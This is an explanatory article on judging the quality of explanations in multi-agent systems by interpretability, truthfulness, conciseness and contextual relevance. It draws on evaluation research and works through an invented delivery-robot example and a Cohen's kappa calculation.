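# Judging the quality of explanations in multi-agent systems: interpretability, truthfulness, conciseness and contextual relevance

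## What an explanation is in a system of several agents, and the four criteria for judging it

In a multi-agent system, several agents each choose their own actions and affect one another's results. An agent can be a delivery robot, a bidding program, a car or the person driving it. When something odd happens, people ask why, and sometimes another agent needs the answer too. Whoever answers is the explainer, and whoever receives the answer is the explainee. Woodgate, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, name four criteria for judging the answer: interpretability (whether the explainee understands and predicts better afterwards), truthfulness, conciseness, and relevance to the context in which someone asked.

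Most research on explaining artificial intelligence considers the simpler case of one person and one system in a single exchange. Explaining a system of several agents is harder because its behaviour arises from their interactions, and an investigator cannot always work it out by examining the agents one at a time. Agents can also join, leave and take on new roles, so a good explanation may be out of date within days.

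### What can need explaining

The simplest question is why a single agent took an action. Every agent chooses its actions using a policy, which is a written or learned rule, and an explainer can often answer by pointing to the part of the policy that applied. Even then, another agent may have caused the action. Woodgate and colleagues describe work by Torta, Micalizio and Sormano on agents that trace how earlier actions in a shared plan, including other agents' actions, may have affected later ones.

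No single agent's policy explains a joint decision. A committee, for example, forms a common intention and acts as though it were one agent, so an explanation of what it did has to describe the shared plan and the coordination protocol, meaning the rules by which the members fit their actions together. Other groups, such as the students in a classroom or the recipients of a welfare payment, share only a label. Their members act separately, and nobody planned the combined result. Woodgate and colleagues, drawing on psychological work by O'Laughlin and Malle, say that intentions can explain what a jointly acting group does, whereas explaining the behaviour of an aggregate group requires the history of causes behind it.

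Multi-agent systems can also produce patterns that no agent chose. Woodgate and colleagues take an example from traffic research by Arnott, de Palma and Lindsey. When all the drivers in a queue learn of another road, each sees a chance to save time by switching, and the result can be a longer delay for everyone. If only some of them learn of it, everyone can benefit, though some more than others. In the first case, each driver can truthfully say she switched because the other road looked quicker, but all their answers together would not explain the jam. An explanation also has to include a fact about the system, namely how many drivers had the same information at the same time.

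### Two robots at a corridor

In an invented example, two delivery robots, A and B, meet at a corridor with room for only one of them. Each robot computes a score equal to the urgency of its parcel (0, 1 or 2), plus 2 if its battery is low. The robot with the higher score passes first, and on a tie B passes first. A carries a parcel of urgency 2 and has a good battery, so it scores 2. B carries a parcel of urgency 1 and has a low battery, so it scores 3 and passes first while A waits.

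Someone asks why. There are three candidate explanations:

- **E1:** "Robot A waited because robot B's parcel was more urgent."
- **E2:** "Robot A waited because robot B's battery was low, and a low battery outranks urgency."
- **E3:** "Each robot scores its parcel's urgency (0 to 2) plus 2 if its battery is low. The higher score passes first; on a tie, B does. A scored 2 and B scored 3, so robot A waited."

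E1 is false because A had the more urgent parcel. E2 is true of this event but slightly simplified as a rule, because a low battery adds two points to a score and does not decide the outcome by itself. E3 is exact.

Even two invented robots can produce a joint result and a pattern that neither chose. A waited, but its own score does not explain why, because the order of passing depended on comparing both scores. Suppose the robots met equally often in each of the 36 possible combinations of urgency and battery. B would go first in 22 of them and A in 14. The scoring treats the two robots alike, so the tie rule accounts for the whole gap. A customer who noticed that A's parcels tend to arrive late would be asking about a pattern that is neither robot's goal. None of the three candidate explanations would help her much, because all three concern a single meeting.

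### Explaining to people and explaining to agents

Woodgate and colleagues distinguish explanations that agents give to people from those that agents give to each other, which differ most obviously in format. A software agent may take a table of numbers or a message in an agreed protocol, and may store far more information than a person could. A person needs ordinary terms but is much better at following social dynamics. In the invented corridor case, robot A needs only the number 3 from B, but a warehouse worker would not understand that number on its own.

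The two kinds of explainee also need explanations for different reasons. An agent that works alongside others has a model of them, which may cover their beliefs, goals, capabilities or reward function (the quantity a learning agent tries to maximise). When another agent's behaviour departs from that model, the first agent predicts and coordinates badly, and information from the other agent can correct the model. A natural measure of an explanation's quality is therefore how much it improves the receiving agent's performance on its task. For people, Woodgate and colleagues base the need for explanations on autonomy and dignity. A person should stay in charge of what an agent does on her behalf, and understanding it can be valuable even when it doesn't make any task easier. Measuring task performance alone would miss that value.

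Designers who explain agents to people often use the words people use to explain each other, saying that an agent "believed" the corridor was free or "intended" to deliver first. Research supports this practice. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences on how people explain things to one another. He reports that people want contrastive explanations (why this rather than that?), that they expect one or two selected causes and almost never the complete set, and that explaining is a social act, in which the explainer adapts the explanation to what she thinks the explainee believes. The explainee in his survey is always a person, so it is unclear how much of this applies when the explainee is software. A program that can read the whole scoring rule in a millisecond has no obvious need for a selection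 of causes.

Agents may also be dishonest with one another. Those with a common goal do better when they can understand one another's behavior, but those with conflicting goals may, as Woodgate and colleagues note, obscure their plans or act in ways meant to mislead. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that an explanation is meant to inform, and has to check it against something other than the explainer's word.

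### What makes an explanation useful

Woodgate and colleagues follow the philosopher Peter Achinstein in defining an explanation as a communication about some object that an explainer gives to an explainee with the intention of making that object understandable. This definition separates whether something is an explanation from whether it is a good one. Because it depends on the explainer's intention rather than the effect, an explanation that is false or fails to make the object understandable still counts. E1 in the invented case qualifies if the person who offered it meant to make A's waiting understandable.

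For the second question they add two conditions. An explanation is useful if

1. it reduces the explainee's uncertainty about the object, or improves the explainee's predictions of it, and
2. the information in it is truthful.

They also propose measuring an explanation's usefulness by comparing the inferences the explainee draws from past observations alone with those the explainee draws from the same observations plus the explanation. The explanation is useful to the extent that the second set is better. (How to quantify the improvement belongs with the tests of understanding.) A technician who wrote the scoring rule for the two robots therefore gains little or nothing from hearing it recited, however accurately.

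Both conditions are necessary because either can hold without the other. A commuter who believes that buses arrive in bunches because the drivers choose to travel together will correctly expect bunches but be wrong about the cause. Her prediction will fail as soon as somebody changes the real cause, which is presumably the timetable or the traffic. A complete printout of a learned policy, on the other hand, may be entirely true and leave its reader as puzzled as before. Woodgate and colleagues warn in an appendix that too much weight on interpretability can put understandability above truth. An evaluator who tested only the first condition would have this problem.

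The proposed measures for evaluating explanations are interpretability, truthfulness, conciseness and relevance to the context of the communicative act. The last two cover length and fit, which the definition does not mention. The list is introduced with "such as", so it is not presented as complete, and it is followed directly by a mention of scope, meaning whether an explanation holds for one case only or for other settings too. The criteria come from earlier work on evaluation: a set of measures by Hoffman and colleagues, a scoresheet by Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, and *Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Recommender Systems* (2023) by Hulstijn, Tchappi and colleagues.

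### The four criteria and Grice's maxims

The four criteria seem less arbitrary beside a much older list by the philosopher of language Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) proposed that people in conversation follow a cooperative principle, by which each contributes what the purpose of the talk requires at that point. He sorted the more specific rules under four headings: Quantity, Quality, Relation and Manner.

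The psychologist Denis Hilton extended the rules of conversation to explanation, in an argument Miller sets out at length. Hilton divides explaining into two stages. The explainer first diagnoses the cause and then presents it to somebody. The second stage is a conversation, so the rules of conversation apply to it, and a real cause may still make a bad explanation because it does not answer the question or because the explainee already knew it. Hulstijn and colleagues reach the same conclusion more directly, arguing that an explanation is a form of assertion and that Grice's maxims govern assertions. Their practical aim was a system that recommends recipes and gives reasons for them. A user might ask for toasted white bread, be told to eat wholemeal, and ask why. A suitable reply connects her stated wish to lose weight with the number of quick calories in the two kinds of bread.

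Woodgate and colleagues do not match their criteria to the maxims, but the match is easy to make.

| Criterion | What it measures | Nearest maxim |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How far the explanation improves the explainee's understanding and predictions of the behaviour | Manner: avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be orderly |
| Truthfulness | How far its content matches what actually caused the behaviour | Quality: say nothing you believe false, and nothing for which you lack evidence |
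| Conciseness | How short it is for what it conveys | Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more |
| Contextual relevance | How well it fits the question, the asker and the situation | Relation: be relevant |

The criteria and maxims in each row do not match exactly, and the differences affect measurement. For truthfulness, Grice's rules of Quality concern the speaker's beliefs and evidence. A supervisor who misread the robots' records and offered E1 in good faith would have said nothing she believed to be false, but E1 would still be wrong about the cause. The truthfulness criterion has to be stricter than the maxim because a program that generates explanations may have no beliefs to inspect.

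Quantity requires a speaker to say enough but not too much, and these two requirements work against each other. Only the second sounds like conciseness, but the words "for what it conveys" bring in the first, since silence is short but explains nothing. Grice also put "be brief" under Manner, so brevity appears under two of his headings. Interpretability requires much more than Manner does, because an explainer can follow every rule of clear expression and still leave the explainee's predictions unchanged. Miller observes that Relation can be read as a strategy for satisfying Quantity, since leaving out irrelevant material brings an explanation to roughly the right length. An evaluator who scores relevance and conciseness separately should therefore expect the two scores to move together sometimes.

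The criteria can also conflict, as Grice's maxims often do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of a clash between Quantity and Quality, in which a speaker may have to choose between saying less than the listener wants and saying something for which she has too little evidence. An explainer who has seen only part of what the agents did faces the same choice.

Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, so they read more into a remark than the words contain. Grice called this implicature. Miller gives the example of a guest who, asked about the food, replies that it was certainly healthy. In the invented case, suppose someone asks why robot A waited and hears only that B's parcel had urgency 1. That is true, but it implies that the parcel was the reason, although B's parcel would have had lower priority than A's without the low battery. A sentence-by-sentence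 check would find no error, so to judge truthfulness the evaluator has to test the cause that a listener would infer.

### The other meaning of "interpretability"

Machine learning uses "interpretability" in another sense, usually to describe a model, so a small decision tree is interpretable and a deep neural network is not. The usage has never been consistent. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, quote a complaint that conference papers use the term as if it had a formal technical meaning, when it has none. They try to clarify it by separating three things.

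The first is the algorithm itself, which they write as L. The second is the interpretation, 𝕀, a representation of the logic inside L. The third is the explanation, 𝔼, by which they mean the understanding that a human user reaches with the help of the interpretation. In their notation

$$\mathbb{E} = \mathbb{I}(L(R \times F, T))$$

where R stands for the records from which the algorithm learned, F for the features in each record (age or height, say) and T for the categories or values that it learned to predict. They keep "interpretability" for descriptions of the agent's logic and "explainability" for what the user understands. This is nearly the reverse of the usage in Woodgate and colleagues, for whom interpretability is a relation between an observer and the thing observed, and the observer's improvement is the mark of it. As one of the four criteria the word has that second meaning. A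 simple model can come with a hopeless explanation, and a complicated one with a good explanation.

Rosenfeld and Richardson define three further terms for sorting explanations. *Explicitness* is how immediately understandable the intended user finds the interpretation, so it varies with the user's expertise. *Faithfulness* is how closely the interpretation's logic resembles the algorithm's. A *justification* is an account of why a decision is correct, without any information about how the system made it, and it doesn't need to be faithful.

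Faithfulness is close to truthfulness as the four criteria define it. Explicitness covers only part of interpretability, since a user may understand every word of an explanation and still predict no better than before. Justification has no counterpart among the criteria and needs the most attention. In the invented case, an operator might defend the outcome by saying that a robot with a flat battery would block the corridor for everybody. This is sensible and may well persuade the person who asked, but it does not mention the scores, and it would be just as persuasive if the robots had tossed a coin. A justification lets the explainee judge whether the decision was a good one, but she cannot use it to work out what the robots will do next time unless the system happens to decide in the way the justification suggests.

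Rosenfeld and Richardson recommend a separate score for each of their three elements: the agent's performance, the interpretation, and the user's understanding. Separate scores keep evaluators from trusting unchecked explanations just because the system makes good decisions. Their description of the third score is a bit inconsistent, though. In one place it measures the user's understanding, and in another it measures the user's acceptance of the interpretation. A user can accept an interpretation that she has misunderstood, and a good justification may lead her to do so.

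### Objective and subjective measures

Acceptance and understanding also need different measures. Objective measures come from the explanation itself, the system's logs or the explainee's performance, while subjective measures come from people's reported opinions of an explanation, usually on a rating scale. Hulstijn and colleagues count task completion, duration, comprehension and the number of misunderstandings as objective measures, and satisfaction, trust, and how useful or easy to use the system seems as subjective ones.

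Comprehension belongs in the first group, even though it happens inside a person's head, because an evaluator can test it. She can ask the explainee to reproduce part of the explanation or predict what the system will do, then mark the answer right or wrong. Asking him whether he feels that he understands seems to measure the same thing, but this measure is subjective and may not agree with the test score.

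The wording of a question can blur the line between an objective test and an opinion. Hoffman and colleagues drew up a yes-or-no checklist of what makes an explanation good, for developers to apply as an objective test. Hulstijn and colleagues point out that its items are worded as if an end user were speaking, with phrases such as "helps me understand" and "is satisfying". A developer who answers yes to such an item is still giving an opinion. To make the test objective, Hulstijn and colleagues would have the developer compare the specified behaviour with the log files, for instance by checking whether a user who asked how the system works received an answer to that question or to another one. They would also have at least two people code the logs and check that their codes agree.

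Hulstijn and colleagues want to measure both users' opinions and what the system logs record, because each can help explain the other. They give the example of a system that most users like but one group does not. The logs might show that the dissatisfied users had longer dialogues, and reading those dialogues might reveal a specific misunderstanding that a designer can fix. When the two kinds of measure disagree, which counts for more depends on the purpose of the evaluation, and this should be decided during planning.

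Each of the four criteria can be measured in both ways, though not equally well. A person can judge fairly well whether an explanation answered her question, and reasonably well whether it was too long, but her opinion of its truthfulness is worth much less. She can report its plausibility, meaning how convincing it looks, but a false explanation can look very convincing. In the invented corridor case, a worker who sees only two robots, one of them standing still, can't know whether the parcel or the battery was the deciding factor, whereas the robots' logs contain both scores.

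## Planning the evaluation: purpose, audience, measures and judges

In the invented corridor case, the best of the three candidate explanations depends on why somebody wants one. A technician looking for a fault in the scoring rule needs E3, while a worker deciding whether to drag robot A out of the way may do better with E2. An evaluator should therefore settle the purpose and audience first, then the measures, then the judges, all before collecting any data. There are so many measures that an evaluator who chooses them afterwards can probably find one that favours the explanation she prefers. In *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 seminar at the German computer science centre Dagstuhl, Stumpf, Teso and Daly mention a review by Timo Speith, who found nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications.

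### What the explanation is for, and for whom

People usually want explanations so they can debug a system, decide whether to accept its decision, work alongside it, or audit it.

For debugging and improvement, Stumpf and colleagues prioritise the joint performance of the person and the system, and the quality of the explanations, including their stability (similar cases get similar explanations) and whether people can act on them. User satisfaction matters less, since the reader is trying to fix something. They also warn against measuring the system only before and after repairs. That comparison shows that the repairs worked, but a good developer might have made the same repairs without explanations, so the experiment has to compare people who repair the system with explanations and people who repair it without them. For a study in which doctors correct a program that classifies tumours,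 the seminar's participants suggested 20 images, with the program wrong on three. If it made many more mistakes, the doctors might stop trusting it, which would spoil the other measurements.

An evaluation for an audit should measure whether the auditor understands the system, whether the explanations match its decisions, and how many cases they cover. It can leave out joint performance and users' reliance on the system. In the invented corridor case, an account of one meeting covers one of 36 combinations of urgency and battery, so an auditor would want the rule in E3. Stumpf and colleagues also include the auditor's own reported trust in the system, which seems out of place, because an auditor who discovers that a system is unfair has done her job well and should trust it less.

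If the purpose is to help people accept or reject a system's decisions, the evaluator needs to know whether they follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The evaluator can have each person answer alone, then show them the system's answer and count how often they switch when the two differ. If the purpose is teamwork, the evaluator needs a joint task, which belongs with the tests of understanding.

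Evaluators need to consider the audience separately. In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) tell them to identify the stakeholders, then their goals, then the risks in that setting and how much risk is acceptable. An elderly person with a robot at home needs to know less about how it works than an agency that certifies such robots. IEEE P7001, an engineering standard for transparency, divides the people who receive explanations into five groups: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with expert witnesses. Winikoff and colleagues chose not to sort their own questions by group, because an interview study had found that people move between roles and sometimes take on roles other than their own. For example, a warehouse manager might ask about the robots as a user and later as an accident investigator.

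### The scoresheet, field by field

Once the evaluator knows the audience, she can use the scoresheet to record what explanations a system can offer. It is a short form with tick boxes and a few written answers, and it has no total score.

The form starts with basic information about whether the source code and any training data are available, and whether the evaluator can reach the system's developers and trusted experts in the field. It covers access to people because code is of limited use without someone to guide the reader through it. Winikoff and colleagues suggest noting separately how quickly the developers reply and how reluctant they might be to discuss a weakness.

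The next field is veracity, their word for truthfulness, one of the four criteria. The evaluator marks the reliability of the explanations as low or high and records what the developers did to ensure it. Reliability is easiest to defend when the explanations come directly from the part of the system that makes the decisions, or from a log of what it did. If they come from a proxy model, a simpler model built to imitate the system, somebody has to check that the proxy and the system agree. The evaluator can ask the developers how they generate explanations, or look for two situations in which the system behaves differently although the explanation mentions only features that the situations share. In the invented corridor case, changing B's battery from low to good makes A go first, while both parcels stay the same. An explanation that mentions only the parcels, as E1 does, cannot account for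 the difference.

Two boxes then cover global explanations, which describe the system in general. One covers how the system works (its structure and process), and the other covers how well it works (its performance, its risks and the situations in which nobody should use it). If the system learned from data, the evaluator also looks for the source of the data and how the developers prepared it.

The rest of the form covers local explanations, which explain particular events. The evaluator notes whether different people can get different explanations, whether they can ask for more, and whether an explanation gives a degree of confidence and a scope (how far it holds beyond this case). She also ticks the concepts that the explanations use: examples, features, beliefs, events, goals, actions, preferences or values. The form includes beliefs, goals and values partly because people use them to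 explain one another's behaviour.

The types of question that the system can answer come next. Factual questions can also be about the future, such as "Will robot A wait next time?"

| Question type | Example from the invented corridor case | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did? | Did robot A wait? | Yes |
| Why? | Why did it wait? | B had the higher score |
| Why not? | Why didn't A go first? | Its score of 2 was below B's 3 |
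| Contrastive | Why did B go first rather than A? | B's low battery added 2 points |
| What if? | What if B's battery had been good? | B would have scored 1, and A would have gone first |
| How to be? | What single change would have let A go first? | A good battery in B, or a low one in A |
| How to still be? | What could change and still leave A waiting? | The urgency of either parcel, or of both |

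E1, E2 and E3 all address the "why" question, but only E3 contains enough information to work out the other answers. The last field, automation, records whether the system generates explanations itself, helps a person construct them, or leaves the task entirely to a person.

Winikoff and colleagues filled in the form for six systems. They expected ChatGPT, which they asked to recommend activities for visitors to a city, to do poorly, but it did quite well at giving many types of explanation. However, they found no information about any measures to make those explanations reflect the actual reasons for its answers, so nobody could rely on them. They also assessed a mobile service robot that plans tasks such as serving coffee and logs what it did and why. Its explanations are reliable because they come directly from its planner, but a developer has to extract them from the log by hand. Someone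 who wants a quick answer would therefore prefer ChatGPT, but someone investigating why the robot scalded a person with coffee would want its log.

Another of the six was a method for explaining teams of learning agents. Its question types did not clearly match the form's boxes, and Winikoff and colleagues had to decide that one of them, when certain agents take certain actions, came closest to "how to be". They also assessed a taxi scheduler with one module that could support reliable explanations and another that offered none. For such systems they recommend a single annotated form, or a form for each module if the notes become unmanageable. An evaluator with several different agents has the same choice.

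So far only its authors have used the scoresheet, and nobody knows whether two independent assessors would fill it in the same way. It also covers the four criteria unevenly. Veracity corresponds to truthfulness, and the boxes for question types and customisation bear on contextual relevance, but there are no fields for an explanation's length, whether it improved anyone's understanding, or which agents it mentions. The scoresheet is therefore most useful for finding out what a system can offer, before anyone measures how good its explanations are.

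### Choosing the measures

In *Measures for explainable AI*, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) arrange measures along a sequence that runs from the explanation, through the user's mental model (her own understanding of how the system works), to her performance. Initial instruction gives the user a rough mental model, which explanations and experience refine. A better model should then improve her performance and make her trust better match what the system can do. Evaluators can measure each stage. Hoffman and colleagues admit that this sequence is deficient as psychology, and they say elsewhere that people rarely make sense of a system in one pass.

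The sequence still helps locate a failure. Suppose that workers in the invented warehouse like E3 but cannot predict which robot will go first. The explanation satisfied them without improving their mental models. If they predict correctly but get no more work done, poor understanding was probably not limiting their work.

For the explanation itself, Hoffman and colleagues supply two sets of seven statements. Researchers answer yes or no to the goodness checklist, and they should not be the researchers who built the system. Users rate the statements on the satisfaction scale from 1 to 5 after they have worked with it. In shortened form, the two sets are:

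| Topic | Goodness checklist (researchers) | Satisfaction scale (users) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Helps me understand how the tool works | I know from it how the tool works |
| Satisfaction | Is satisfying | Is satisfying |
| Detail | Is sufficiently detailed | Has sufficient detail |
| Completeness | Is sufficiently complete | Seems complete |
| Use | Helps me know how to use the tool | Tells me how to use the tool |
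| Accuracy of the tool | Lets me know how accurate or reliable the tool is | Shows me how accurate the tool is |
| Trustworthiness of the tool | Lets me know how trustworthy the tool is | (no item) |
| Usefulness | (no item) | Is useful to my goals |

The two lists are nearly the same and differ mainly in who answers them and when. Hoffman and colleagues say they built the satisfaction scale from attributes that include trustworthiness, but none of the scale's seven items mentions it.

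More importantly, neither list has an item on whether the explanation is true, whether it is too long, or whether it answers the question that was asked. The accuracy items concern the tool. A worker who had never seen the logs could honestly give E1 high marks on most of the satisfaction scale. An evaluator who wants to cover all four criteria needs other measures for truthfulness, conciseness and relevance. She also needs a rule for combining the scores, which she should fix in advance too.

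Dodge and Burnett (2020), in *Position*, argue that researchers rely too much on users and have neglected checklists. In one of their own studies, participants saw 14 decisions by a game-playing agent in a two-hour session, although the agent had trained for 30,000 episodes. A user with so little exposure can judge only the few explanations she happens to see. Dodge and Burnett would rather judge the template, the fixed wording with blanks that produces all the explanations. A developer can run a template on a whole test set and look at thousands of results.

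They did this with a program that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Its template reported how many similar people in the training data had done so. For some defendants, the program predicted reoffending but the explanation reported that only 25% of similar people had reoffended, which is evidence against the prediction. Such cases were rare, so a user might never see one. Mentioning only the people who did reoffend would remove the contradiction but leave out part of the truth. Dodge and Burnett think most people would call that a worse template, but they know of no measure of how much worse it is. The same approach is easy to apply to the invented corridor case. A developer could run E3's wording through all 36 combinations, 8 of which are ties, and quickly see whether the sentence about scores still made sense when both robots had a 2.

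Later measures in the sequence assess the system in use. Hulstijn and colleagues judge how easy the system actually is to use by the length of dialogues, the number of misunderstandings and the time it takes to learn the system. They measure perceived ease of use and perceived usefulness with questionnaires from the Technology Acceptance Model, a long-established model in which these two perceptions determine whether a person intends to use a system. They would measure trust partly by willingness to recommend the system to others. Surprisingly, although they call an objectively established change in behaviour the ultimate test of a recommender, in their table of metrics users report the change themselves. Records of what users bought or cooked would be better, because people do not report their own diets reliably.

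The order of evaluation also matters, since no study can include everything. Stumpf and colleagues recommend checking an explanation's fidelity and stability before running any user study. This saves money, because a user study of E1 could at best show that people understood something false. They also recommend comparing people's reported understanding with their test results, since people who overrate their understanding may rely on a system when they shouldn't.

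### Evidence that ratings do not predict performance

Ratings are easy to collect, but evaluators need to know whether the explanations that people rate highly are also the ones that help them. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this with photographs of food in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. Participants saw 24 plates and decided whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients in each. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, also answered and gave two kinds of explanation. Inductive explanations showed four photographs of plates that the AI treated as similar, and deductive explanations listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Every participant who received explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the session.

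Buçinca and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment. In the first, participants did a proxy task, an artificial task that stands in for the real one. They knew the true fat content and had to predict what the AI would decide. In the second, participants did the actual task, judging the fat content themselves. The researchers kept 183 of 200 online participants for the proxy task and 102 of 113 for the actual task. Of the 102, 18 had no AI, 19 had AI recommendations without explanations, and 65 had recommendations with explanations.

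| | Inductive (example photographs) | Deductive (ingredient lists) |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: trust, 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Actual task: trust, 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Actual task: share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Actual task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Actual task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

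People's preference reversed between the two tasks, so a designer relying on the proxy task would have chosen the explanations that people liked less in real use. In the actual task, people were worse at catching the AI's mistakes with the explanations they preferred and trusted.

That last difference is large, but it applies only when the AI was wrong, a condition that people who cite the study sometimes leave out. There was no significant difference when the AI was right, or overall. Weighting the figures by the AI's 75% accuracy gives about 74% correct for the inductive explanations and 73% for the deductive ones. The choice between them would matter a great deal where errors are frequent or serious, and very little elsewhere.

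Explanations of either kind helped somewhat. Participants got 46% right on their own, 68% with recommendations, and 74% with recommendations and explanations. Repeating both experiments with almost the same set-up gave the same main results.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. The proxy task forces people to study the explanation, and there they found the deductive kind more demanding. In the actual task, they could accept the recommendation without reading the ingredient list. A follow-up partly fits this account. When 11 people did the actual task while thinking aloud, which also forces attention, 8 preferred the inductive explanations, as people had in the proxy task. But these participants also agreed more often with the AI's mistakes when the explanation was inductive, the opposite of the result in the larger experiment. That may mean little with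 only 11 people, but it is a reason not to assume that example photographs generally reduce overtrust.

All this concerns one person with one simulated system. Explanations of several agents probably demand more effort, so if effort is the cause, the problem may well be worse in multi-agent systems. No multi-agent version of the experiment supports that guess.

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) argues more generally that a single score cannot capture explanation quality, because quality has several dimensions that can vary independently. Suppose an explanation is convincing and true of system A. If system B replaces A and gives the same answers by a different process, the explanation is just as convincing but no longer true. Any score computed from the wording alone will be the same for both systems.

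Schuff and colleagues also tested whether automatic scores agree with people's opinions, using HotpotQA, a public competition in which programs answer questions and pick out the sentences that support their answers. Seventy-five participants each rated 25 answers from one of 15 systems. Ten systems were real entries, and five were artificial ones made from correct or random material. Most of the correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5, where 1 means that the two rank the systems identically. The correlation between the ratings and the score used to rank entries also fell over time, from moderately positive to low and even negative. Schuff and colleagues interpret this as an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming for it. With ten real systems and five raters for each, the decline over time is suggestive at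 best.

The data from Schuff and colleagues clearly show that automatic scores failed to stand in for people's ratings, but they give less support to the idea that the dimensions of quality are independent. In a statistical analysis of which measures rise and fall together, ratings of how useful, consistent and usable the explanations were formed one group. Another study they cite found a correlation of 0.82 between people's ratings of clarity and informativeness. The dimensions may be independent in principle, but raters do not seem to separate them very well. Adding more rating questions may therefore provide less new information than adding one different measure, such as a test or a comparison with the logs.

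User satisfaction is still worth measuring. Schuff and colleagues themselves point out that people will not use an explanation that helps them if they dislike it. Hulstijn and colleagues recommend objective measures for testing single features, but user satisfaction for judging a system's overall success. If the aim is for warehouse staff to accept the robots and stop overriding them, their satisfaction is part of the result, whether or not it predicts anything else. This argument holds only if someone has checked the explanation's truth by other means. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which misleading explanations made people trust a biased model almost ten times as much as truthful ones did, so the misleading explanations would have scored higher on a measure of acceptance alone.

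### Developers, users or language models as judges

Developers can read logs and examine templates, so they are the natural judges of truthfulness. But they are poor at judging whether an explanation is clear to anyone else, and Dodge and Burnett warn of designers who rely on their own assumptions about what users need. Users can say whether an explanation answered their question, but their time is expensive and they see only a few cases. Since about 2023, many evaluators have therefore also tried using large language models as judges.

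*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two models, GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, with 38 people as judges of explanations. A small neural network had classified flowers as one of two species of iris, using four measurements of each flower. The judges received either a list of how much each measurement had counted (produced by LIME, a common method), some similar flowers with their predicted species, or no explanation. They named the species on the basis of the explanation, then rated it on five statements adapted from Hoffman and colleagues' work. Each model produced 38 sets of responses, to match the 38 people.

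Both people and models rated either kind of explanation above no explanation. Neither model's ratings of understandability differed significantly from people's for either kind. The results were mixed for satisfaction, completeness, usefulness and trust. GPT-4o's average ratings differed significantly from people's for the similar flowers but not for the LIME lists. Both models' ratings also differed significantly between the two kinds of explanation on most statements, while people's ratings did not differ significantly on any. In the objective part, GPT-4o named the species about equally well with and without explanations, so its accuracy did not indicate their quality. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can assist human judges but not yet replace them.

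Two features of the design weaken even the favourable results. Telling an explanation from a blank space is an easy test for a judge. Also, 38 responses from one model are not equivalent to responses from 38 people, because the statistics imply that GPT-4o gave almost identical ratings every time, so repeating the question added very little evidence. Both models are now old, and a newer one might do better or differ from people in new ways. An evaluator who wants to use a language model should compare that model with human judges on a sample of her own explanations.

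Another approach is to have several language models judge together. *MAREval* (2025) describes a system that judges the explanations accompanying product recommendations. One agent plans the evaluation as a structured debate, a second keeps the discussion on topic, and a third combines the results of several rounds. Repeated sampling evens out chance variation. The paper reports closer alignment with human judgments than earlier methods, and much less variation between runs. When an online shop tried the system, engagement and revenue rose. Part of the data is proprietary, so the result is hard for outsiders to check. Revenue is also an odd standard for an explanation, because a false explanation may sell a product as well as a true one.

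A judge that agrees with people also misses the errors they miss. A language model given only the text of E1 has no more information about the invented robots' batteries than the worker in the corridor does. If it is also given the logs, it can compare E1 with the scores and find the error. The material an evaluator gives the judge may therefore matter as much as the choice of judge.

### Measuring agreement between judges

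Wang and colleagues compared average ratings, which can match even when two judges disagree about almost every explanation. To learn whether judges agree case by case, the evaluator has to compare their ratings of the same explanations, whether the judges are two people, two models, or one of each.

Suppose, in another invented example, that two raters mark 50 explanations as relevant or not relevant:

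| | Rater 2: relevant | Rater 2: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: relevant | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| Rater 1: not relevant | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Total | 35 | 15 | 50 |

They agree on 38 of the 50, or 76%, which looks respectable. But both raters say "relevant" most of the time, and two people who do that will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

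Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.76, and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if each rater handed out her verdicts at random while keeping her own totals. Rater 1 says "relevant" 37 times in 50 and rater 2 says it 35 times in 50, so

$$p_e = \frac{37}{50}\times\frac{35}{50} + \frac{13}{50}\times\frac{15}{50} = 0.518 + 0.078 = 0.596$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.76 - 0.596}{1 - 0.596} \approx 0.41$$

Chance alone would produce agreement on about 30 explanations. The raters agreed on about 8 more than that, out of a possible 20. The table shows that at least one rater marked 20 explanations as not relevant, but both did so for only 8 of them. An evaluator who wants to find and remove bad explanations should be concerned by this low agreement.

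For example, a rater who marked all 50 explanations as relevant without reading them would agree with rater 2 on 35 of them (70%), but kappa would be 0 because it corrects for agreement expected by chance.

Kappa can also mislead when reported alone, because it depends on the mix of verdicts. Had the raters agreed on 19 relevant and 19 irrelevant explanations and split the other 12 evenly, their raw agreement would still be 76%, but kappa would be 0.52. A low kappa may therefore be partly due to a sample with few bad explanations. It is best to report the whole table and to include enough doubtful explanations in the sample for disagreements to show up.

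The 12 disputed explanations are worth reading carefully before the main study begins. Perhaps one rater took "relevant" to mean that the explanation answered the question as worded, while the other took it to mean that the explanation helped the person asking. The evaluator can then clarify the definition and have both raters rate a new batch.

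## Testing whether an explanation is true to what the agent did

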